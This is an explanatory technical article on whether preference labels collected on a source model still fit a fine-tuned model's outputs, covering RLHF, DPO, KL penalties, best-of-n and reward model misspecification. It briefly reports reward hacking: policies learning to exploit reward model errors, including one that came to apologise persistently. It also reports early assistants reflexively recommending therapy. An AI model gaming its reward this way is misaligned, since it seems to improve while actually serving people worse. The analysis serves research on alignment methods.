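# Do human preference labels still fit the outputs of a fine-tuned language model?

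## Preference labels, reward models and policies

Developers use human preference labels to bring a language model's answers closer to what people want. A preference label records which of two or more responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with that predictor. The adjustment is meant to change what the language model writes, but the annotators compared responses the model gave before it was adjusted. Their labels may or may not be a good guide to the adjusted model's outputs, which no annotator has seen.

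### One label, from prompt to update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In this role it is called a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a well-known early example of the full procedure. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then, for a larger set of about 33,000 prompts, they sampled responses from their own models and asked the contractors to rank between four and nine at a time. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, each of which is a label.

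Take just one of them. The prompt $x$ asks for a short summary, the SFT model produces two candidates $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the annotator picks $y_1$. To learn from that choice, developers need an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad s_i = r^*(x,y_i)$$

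The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $r^*$ gives each response a hidden score for how good it is, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

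Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ in its place. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training minimises a cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of labels, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set. If the reward model scores the preferred summary 1 higher than the rejected one, the label contributes a loss of about 0.31. If it scores the preferred summary 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31. Training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order.

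The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to both does not change it. The average covers only $D$. The network outputs a score for any text, but no label has directly constrained its scores for responses unlike anything in $D$.

The last step changes the language model itself. Its parameters are $\theta$, and training looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that does best on the KL-regularised objective:

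$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward-model score of responses that the policy itself produces. (The prompts may come from a separate set; InstructGPT used about 31,000 with no labels attached.) The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavy it is. KL divergence measures the distance:

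$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The two policies are identical at 0 nats. At 5 nats, a response from the new policy is on average (by geometric mean) about 150 times as likely under that policy as under the reference.

In each update, the policy generates a response and the reward model scores it. The training algorithm subtracts the penalty from the score and compares the result with the policy's average for that prompt. It makes the response more probable if the result is above average and less probable if it is below. The process then repeats with the slightly changed policy. The annotator's choice of summary remains only as a small influence on $\phi$.

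The reward model's loss averages over pairs in $D$, while the policy's objective averages over responses sampled from the current policy, $y\sim\pi_\theta$. If all the labelled responses came from the SFT model, the two distributions of responses coincide at the first update and separate after it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute overoptimisation to this separation. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by the true standard stalls or falls. The KL penalty is partly a defence against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the policy's outputs. The penalty limits how far the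 policy moves, but it adds no information about more distant responses.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same labels without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the objective above. Fix a prompt, divide by $-\beta$, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation over policies $\pi$:

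$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Summed over all responses this does not equal one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

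$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

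Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, in which $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, apply the same cross-entropy loss as before, and the result is

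$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each step makes the policy favour the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly, relative to the reference model, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The underlying idea, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, is that the reward model and the optimal policy are two views of the same object.

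DPO also depends on old outputs. In its basic form, the policy generates nothing during training, so every gradient comes from pairs already in $D$, however far the policy has moved from them. Rafailov and colleagues addressed a related problem in 2023. They wanted developers to be able to reuse public preference datasets, but the model that wrote the responses is often unavailable to use as a reference. They therefore trained a substitute on the preferred responses, which brings $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ closer to the original model.

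### What "on-policy" means

The source policy is the model whose outputs the annotators compared. The current policy is the model at a given point in fine-tuning. Labels on outputs of the current policy are on-policy, and labels on outputs of an earlier or different model are off-policy.

Real datasets can mix responses from several policies. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from supervised models, and some came from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta got alternative responses for annotators either by sampling from a pool of models or by having a model rewrite responses under expert-designed prompts.

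The term "on-policy" is also used loosely. In reinforcement learning, it strictly means that the data for an update come from the most recent version of the policy. Human labels can hardly meet that standard, because the policy changes with every update. A typical vendor contract delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*. Lambert reports that people who work with preference data use the term more broadly, for labels collected on the current family of models. A developer who calls a dataset on-policy may therefore mean that it contains outputs from the previous checkpoint, which are off-policy in the strict sense. Lambert considers such closely related data important for RLHF, but adds that the need for it is not well documented.

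A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its state is everything it conditions on when it produces the next one: the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the response so far. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out this token-by-token view for a single turn. Ackermann and colleagues instead treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, which keeps the algebra short. The token-level definition makes it easier to say where two policies diverge. If a new model's response departs from every labelled response at the fifth token, the model writes each later token from a state that no labelled response passed through.

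### How labels can fail to represent a new model

The most obvious mismatch is between the responses that annotators compared and those the fine-tuned model now produces. For example, the annotators may have compared cautious two-line summaries, while the model now writes confident paragraphs. Chaudhari and colleagues define output coverage as the share of possible outputs for the dataset's prompts that have received feedback, and context coverage as the share of all possible prompts that appear in the dataset. Both shares are minute for any dataset. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{450}$ strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish that no model would produce. The raw shares are therefore little help in judging whether a particular set of labels suits a particular model. It is more useful to measure how well the labelled outputs cover those that the policy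 actually produces.

The prompts or earlier turns can also differ, even if the model would answer any given prompt much as before. In a conversation, the model writes half of the history and users react to what it wrote, so a new model soon receives contexts that its predecessor never produced. Nie and colleagues trained on fixed conversation histories and optimised only the final reply, which they acknowledge might make the training less on-policy. They then trained the same checkpoint separately on histories from the latest model's traffic and from earlier versions' traffic, and compared the results on real users. Training on the recent histories produced 10.6% more engagement among users who engaged at all, and 1.6% more on a measure of how regularly users engaged. This is decent evidence that contexts become outdated, but only indirect evidence about labels, because the experiment varied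 the prompts for reinforcement learning and not the preference data. Recent traffic also reflects users' latest interests, regardless of any change in the model.

Both of these are forms of covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same. Labels on the right inputs would fix both, but not the remaining problem, which is that annotators may judge the new outputs less reliably, because the outputs are harder to check or because the two being compared are nearly alike. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT answers so close in content that a preference between them is bound to be noisy.

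Preference labels contain some noise from the start. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Nie and colleagues had three people label each of a set of pairs, and found that this noise can hide real progress. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%. When the model was scored against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, the same training appeared to raise accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. These results don't show that noise grows as a model improves, which would need separate evidence.

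In production, the different failures occur together. Nie and colleagues report that a reward model trained on labels up to 23 September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on that day's batch and 57.2% accurate on the batch of 18 October. On labels from live chats between annotators and characters, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. That autumn, Meta was replacing its deployed models, user traffic was changing with them, and the questions put to annotators were changing too, though the guidelines stayed largely the same. A reward model whose training included the October labels reached 72.1% on the October batch in the first of these settings. If the pairs used for scoring were kept out of training, the new labels contained a pattern that a model could learn, so noise alone cannot account for the drop. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from new responses and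 how much from new conversations.

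## How fine-tuning moves a model beyond the labelled outputs

Fine-tuning can turn a response that the source policy almost never gave into the model's usual answer, even for a prompt that annotators saw. The cause is the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ by which the optimal policy scales each response's reference probability, an operation known as exponential tilting. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the normalising sum $Z(x)$ cancels:

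$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Developers usually set $\beta$ well below 1, which magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose $a$ scores 0.5 higher than $b$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would prefer $a$ only 62% of the time. But tilting multiplies the odds of $a$ relative to $b$ by about 150 at $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 17 million at $\beta = 0.03$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 0.1 when training a model to summarise news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with rewards rescaled to unit variance.

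### A small divergence and four pairs

Imagine a prompt that asks for a summary. The source policy, which is also the reference, writes a short plain summary (type A) with probability 0.70, a longer paragraph (B) with probability 0.28 and a bulleted list (C) with probability 0.02. After fine-tuning, the current policy writes them with probabilities 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. At $\beta = 0.1$, rewards of 0 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.52 for C are enough to produce this change. Annotators with those preferences would choose C over A just 63% of the time. The KL divergence is modest:

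$$0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.70} + 0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.28} + 0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.02} \approx 1.56 \text{ nats}$$

(This assumes that the relative probabilities of responses within each type stay the same. Any change there would add to the total.)

Now suppose annotators compare two independently drawn responses at a time. The expected counts in 10,000 pairs are:

| Types in the pair | Source policy | Current policy |
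|---|---:|---:|
| A and A | 4,900 | 100 |
| A and B | 3,920 | 800 |
| B and B | 784 | 1,600 |
| A and C | 280 | 1,000 |
| B and C | 112 | 4,000 |
| C and C | 4 | 2,500 |

The old labels include 392 comparisons between a C response and something else, so a reward model could learn that bulleted lists tend to win. But only 4 pairs compare one list with another, and once half the model's outputs are lists, further training depends heavily on which lists score best. Collecting more labels from the source policy would be very slow, because it would take 6.25 million pairs to get the 2,500 list-to-list comparisons that the current policy produces in 10,000. Reweighting the existing labels would mean counting each of the 4 list-to-list pairs 625 times.

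### How far a higher score takes the model

The same shift can occur without any training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a developer draws $n$ responses from the source policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. If C always scored highest in the example above, the best of 35 draws would be a C response 51% of the time. The source policy generated all of these responses, but the selected ones look very different from a typical set of labelled outputs.

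The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the source policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. For one random draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Comparing that density with the uniform one gives

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 nats for 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went as far as 60,000 draws, which is only about 10 nats. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when each response is so improbable that the $n$ draws are unlikely to contain a repeat.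 For a model with two equally likely outputs, however, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known relation between reward and distance from the initial policy in reinforcement learning. When early assistants were trained at Anthropic, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy for much of training. The paper's explanation is that a small change to a policy alters its average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence.

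The distance a model moves from the source policy has a large effect on how well the labels cover its outputs. To write only responses of a kind that made up a fraction $p$ of the source policy's output, a model must move at least $\log(1/p)$ nats. A move of 4 nats is enough for every response to be of a kind that the source policy gave once in 55 attempts, and 16 nats is enough for a kind it gave once in 9 million.

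Later theory gives the square-root relation firmer limits. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that it is an upper bound on the gain in reward, provided that extreme rewards are sufficiently rare under the reference policy (the technical condition is sub-Gaussian tails). Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain for the optimal policy:

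$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\right]$$

When the tilt is slight, the two divergences are nearly equal and the gain is approximately $\sigma_r\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of reward under the reference policy. This square-root rule may not hold when the tilt is large.

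Training runs fall short of this optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each KL divergence for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and responding safely to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-$n$ came close to the limit throughout. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), stayed well below it even after a search over their settings. Gao and colleagues had also found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement. Reinforcement learning therefore changes the outputs in some ways that don't raise their reward, and a model can move far from the labelled responses while its reward rises only modestly.

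### What the KL penalty restrains

The penalty lowers the reward for a policy that favours text the reference model makes very unlikely. If a string of gibberish gets a high score but has a probability of $e^{-200}$ under the reference model, a policy that always writes it has a divergence of 200 nats. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic in their story-continuation tasks, where they asked annotators to judge only style.

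But the penalty depends on the reference policy's probabilities, not on the labels. In the summary example, each C response is 25 times as likely as before, so its penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 25$, or about 0.32. The penalty would be the same however many pairs of lists annotators had compared. The objective also averages the penalty over prompts, so an average of 1.5 nats could mean no movement on nine prompts out of ten and 15 nats on the tenth.

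Developers sometimes make the penalty very weak. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001. Their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the starting model, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected that they could do without it. Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments. They measured quality with a "gold" reward model, which is larger and stands in for human annotators, and found that the penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve quality at any given KL divergence. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. A weak penalty also magnifies errors in the reward model, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ applies to errors in $r$ as much as to real differences in quality.

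At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues scored a policy's replies during training and compared the scores with those of the labelled responses. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the policy's scores reached the upper tail of the labelled range, where there were few examples to learn from. On ordinary requests for help, its scores remained well inside the range. Many policies from this period recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A single KL figure for the whole policy would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

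### Measured changes in outputs

Ziegler and colleagues recorded a change much like the one from A to C. The share of summaries that opened with the first three words of the source text rose from 1.3% in the original model to 28.3% after fine-tuning for Reddit posts, and from 10.4% to 77.6% for news articles. The fine-tuned models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The researchers' explanation fits the tilting formula. They had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The original model sometimes copied, and because its copied summaries were accurate, training made them more common. The labels still fit the model's outputs because the researchers collected new ones throughout the run. If they had labelled only the original model's outputs, both summaries would have opened with copied words in about 2 of every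 10,000 Reddit pairs, assuming that copying was equally likely for every post.

Fine-tuning often changes the length of responses too. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, point to longer responses as a reason why reward models become inaccurate after PPO. They cite an analysis from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, in which the average response grew from 278 characters before training to 637 tokens after it. The units don't match, so these numbers support the direction of the change but not its size.

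The effect on diversity depends on how strong the tilt is. In the A/B/C example, entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) rises from 0.68 to 0.94 nats because a rare type has become common. With the same rewards and $\beta = 0.03$, C would have more than 99% of the probability and entropy would fall almost to zero. Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF tended to lower their policies' entropy, and they deployed several snapshots of the model at once to give annotators more varied responses.

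*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from mathematics, where the reward need not come from preference labels. When models repeatedly answered problems from the MATH benchmark, the entropy of their final answers was 2.45 for the base model, 1.35 after GRPO and 0.85 after supervised fine-tuning. The proportion of problems with at least one correct answer in 100 attempts rose from 62.0% for the base model to 73.9% after GRPO. The GRPO model's answers were less varied, but they included correct ones that the base model had rarely or never produced. This is only indirect evidence about preference training, which has no answer key and in which annotators may reward style as much as correctness.

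### States within a response

A language model chooses each token from a state that its own earlier tokens helped to create. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the states that the current policy reaches:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_\theta}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

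Here $s_t$ is the state before token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A change of only 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens. The whole change can also come from a single early token. Suppose the first token determines whether a summary is of type A, B or C, and the model continues each type exactly as it did before fine-tuning. The first token then accounts for the full 1.56 nats. Although the later tokens add nothing, half of the responses pass through states that only 2% of the source policy's responses entered.

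Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, studied this problem long before RLHF. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed a learner trained on the states an expert visits, where it chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$. One mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected extra cost can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. With a 0.1% error rate over 100 steps, independent errors would average 0.1 mistakes, while the bound allows 10.

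Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts for itself, and the expert gives the correct action for every state the learner visits. The developer adds these corrections to the earlier data, retrains the learner on everything and repeats the process. If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states it visits, and one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the eventual cost, the total extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert could recover quickly from a mistake, $u$ stays small and this bound grows in proportion to $T$.

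Preference labels have the same problem, since accuracy in the source policy's states guarantees little about accuracy in the current policy's states. The $T^2$ bound does not apply directly, because in reinforcement learning the policy trains in the states it reaches, and only the labels behind its scores come from elsewhere. The reward model also normally scores a complete response once, so a mistake in that score can't change later tokens of the same response. Basic DPO, which trains only on old responses, is closer to the imitation setting.

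DAgger also relies on much more detailed feedback. An expert correcting a 300-token response would supply 300 actions, one for each state, whereas an annotator comparing two such responses makes a single choice and doesn't indicate which tokens decided it. DAgger's results are a good reason to label responses from the current policy, but its guarantee doesn't apply to labels on whole responses.

### States across turns and tool calls

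At each turn of a conversation, Bai and colleagues had annotators choose between two replies to the same history, which included replies from the models deployed at the time. They then reused those histories as prompts for reinforcement learning and treated each reply as one step. The policy learned to continue conversations that other models had begun, but it was not trained on the consequences of its own previous reply. Meta's use of fixed histories had the same limitation.

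The choice of labels can restrict these histories further. When collecting data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked annotators to pick the more harmful of two replies, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on. They concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like.

The state is even more varied when a model uses tools, because it includes search results, error messages and file contents. The KL divergence is still a sum over the model's actions. Tool outputs add nothing to it, because the tools behave the same way whichever policy calls them. If fine-tuning makes a coding model open a different file first, that one decision adds to the divergence, though everything the model reads afterwards may be new.

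Small changes also accumulate over a long task. Suppose that at each of 50 steps a fine-tuned model has a 5% chance of taking an action that the source policy would almost never take. About 92% of its runs would contain at least one such action. In this hypothetical case, old labels could still cover most individual steps but few complete runs. Collecting new labels on complete runs also takes a lot of work, because an annotator must follow two sequences of 50 actions to give one preference.

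## Why a reward model fitted to old labels misjudges new outputs

A reward model can score new outputs wrongly for three reasons. First, it may be unable to represent human judgement exactly, in which case training produces the version that best fits the source policy's outputs. Second, some kinds of response may have too few labels to determine their scores. Third, fine-tuning optimises for high scores, so it tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Collecting more labels on the source policy's outputs directly addresses only the second problem.

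### The best fit for the wrong outputs

Ackermann and colleagues assume unlimited labels, which takes sampling error out of the argument. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the reward model's average cross-entropy loss on pairs that a policy $\pi$ writes and annotators label. As labels on the source policy's outputs accumulate, training approaches the parameters

$$\phi_{\mathrm{src}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\,\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{src}}}(\phi)$$

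Each policy update, however, uses scores for responses from the current policy. The best parameters for those responses are $\phi_{\mathrm{cur}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{cur}}}(\phi)$, and by definition

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{cur}}}(\phi_{\mathrm{src}}) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{cur}}}(\phi_{\mathrm{cur}})$$

The two sides must be equal if the two policies are the same, which is normally true only at the first update. After that, the fitted reward model is an inconsistent estimator, because more labels bring it closer to $\phi_{\mathrm{src}}$, which is the wrong target. The policy gradient depends on the same scores, so it generally becomes inconsistent too. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

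Suppose, for example, that annotators like two-paragraph answers best, so that the true scores of one, two and three paragraphs are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model can only multiply the number of paragraphs by a weight $w$. The source policy writes one paragraph 45% of the time, two 45% and three 10%. Most comparisons between answers of different lengths are then between one and two paragraphs, and with unlimited labels the loss is lowest at $w \approx 0.35$. For a policy that writes one paragraph 10% of the time, two 45% and three 45%, the loss is lowest at $w \approx -0.35$. The reward model fitted to the source policy predicts that annotators will choose three paragraphs over two 59% of the time, but they would do so only 27% of the time.

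This error matters once the model is fine-tuned. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy for this reward model writes three paragraphs in 88% of its answers. The average reward-model score rises from 0.57 to 1.00, while the average true score falls from 0.45 to 0.12. This happens even though no label was missing or mistaken and the KL penalty applied throughout.

A reward model with a separate score for each length would not have this problem. The expected loss on any pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so parameters that get every probability right minimise the loss under every policy. It would learn the scores 0, 1 and 0 from either policy's outputs, and the inequality above would become an equality. The inconsistency therefore requires both covariate shift and a misspecified reward model, meaning one that cannot reproduce human judgement with any setting of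 its parameters.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are generally misspecified. This is plausible, since even the Bradley-Terry model simplifies how people choose. But the argument doesn't show how large the resulting error is for a modern reward model with billions of parameters. They also derive an upper bound on the extra loss, and some of its terms don't shrink as labels accumulate. An upper bound like this allows for a lasting error but doesn't prove that the error is large.

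Making a reward model more flexible does not help it judge responses that the source policy never gives. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many reward functions can fit the same correctly labelled data, even with infinite data. Functions that match on every labelled response can still differ on all other responses.

### Too few labels to determine a score

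Real datasets are finite and contain very few examples of some kinds of response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives the standard formula for the information one comparison provides about a score difference. If annotators choose the first response with probability $p$, the information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. With $n$ comparisons between two evenly matched kinds of response, the standard error of the estimated difference is therefore about $2/\sqrt{n}$.

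That is 0.1 for 400 comparisons and 1 for four, the number of list-to-list pairs in the A/B/C example. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 in the score difference multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7, and an error of 1 multiplies them by 22,000. The approximation also understates the error for so few labels. One time in eight, four comparisons between evenly matched responses will all go the same way, and the loss then keeps falling as the estimated gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. A reward model doesn't estimate each score in isolation, so labels on other responses can help, but only if it generalises from them correctly.

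Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, proved that a single unlucky label can substantially lower a trained policy's reward. They considered three possible responses with true rewards between 0 and 1. In their first construction, the labels cover the best response well, but a poor response appears in only one comparison. Even if its reward is 1 lower than the other response's, the poor response has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, DPO and several related methods make the policy more likely to produce it, because nothing in their objectives marks the label as unreliable. There is at least about a 10% chance that the trained policy's average reward will be more than 0.15 below the best achievable, however many labels the dataset contains.

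In the second construction, the initial model is already the best policy, but the dataset has few labels on the response it is most likely to give. A single chance rejection can cause DPO to cut that response's probability sharply and make the model worse. Staying close to the initial model does not reliably prevent the failure in either construction. Both examples use tiny policy classes, and the labelled responses need not come from the initial model. They show that the failure can happen under mild conditions, but not that it is common in large datasets.

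### The search for overrated responses

If a language model's style changes for reasons unrelated to the reward model, the reward model might overrate its responses as often as it underrates them. Optimising against the reward model skews these errors towards overrating, because overrated responses are more likely to be selected.

Suppose every response to a prompt is equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Replacing one random set of responses with another leaves the average error at 0. But the highest-scoring of 16 responses is overrated by 0.88 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 1.62, so selecting by score appears to improve the responses when it doesn't.

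Usually some of the gain is real. If true quality also varies, independently of the error and with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses scores 1.97 above average and is truly 1.58 better. In this simple model, a fifth of the gain is always illusory, but quality keeps rising with the score. Selection alone therefore can't explain the decline in quality seen in overoptimisation. There must be another cause, such as larger errors on the rare responses that strong optimisation favours. Few labels cover these responses, and the pressure for high scores compounds the problem by selecting the ones the reward model overrates.

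Errors on rare responses barely affect the usual measures of a reward model. Suppose a reward model scores everything correctly except one kind of response, which the source policy produces once in 10,000 attempts. These responses are 1 point worse than the rest, but the reward model scores them 2 points better. The mean squared error on the source policy's outputs is only 0.0009, and fewer than 1 in 4,000 pairs of those outputs include such a response. For a policy that always produces this kind of response, the KL divergence is 9.2 nats and the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.92, less than the 2 points gained in the reward model's score. The optimal policy would write almost nothing else. The same statistical survey makes a similar general point, that the reward model's error on the responses optimisation selects is what matters, not its average error on existing comparisons.

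*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the policy came to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. This is a single case study, but the pattern is what one would expect from optimisation rather than from a passive change of style.

Training may never find a response that the reward model overrates. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step, changing each response's probability in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. They proved that if the reward model errs only on responses that are improbable enough at the start, the policy stays close to the one that correct rewards would have produced. In the example above,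 training might end long before it reached the one-in-10,000 loophole.

This reassurance weakens quickly with longer training. Suppose the errors are at most 1 and the feature vector of each response, from which the policy computes probabilities, has length at most 1. To guarantee that the two policies differ by no more than 1% after one unit of training time, the affected responses must have a total initial probability below about one in a million. For the same guarantee after two units, the limit is about one in 24 billion. These limits come from a worst-case proof, so in real training the policies may stay this close even when the affected responses are much more likely.

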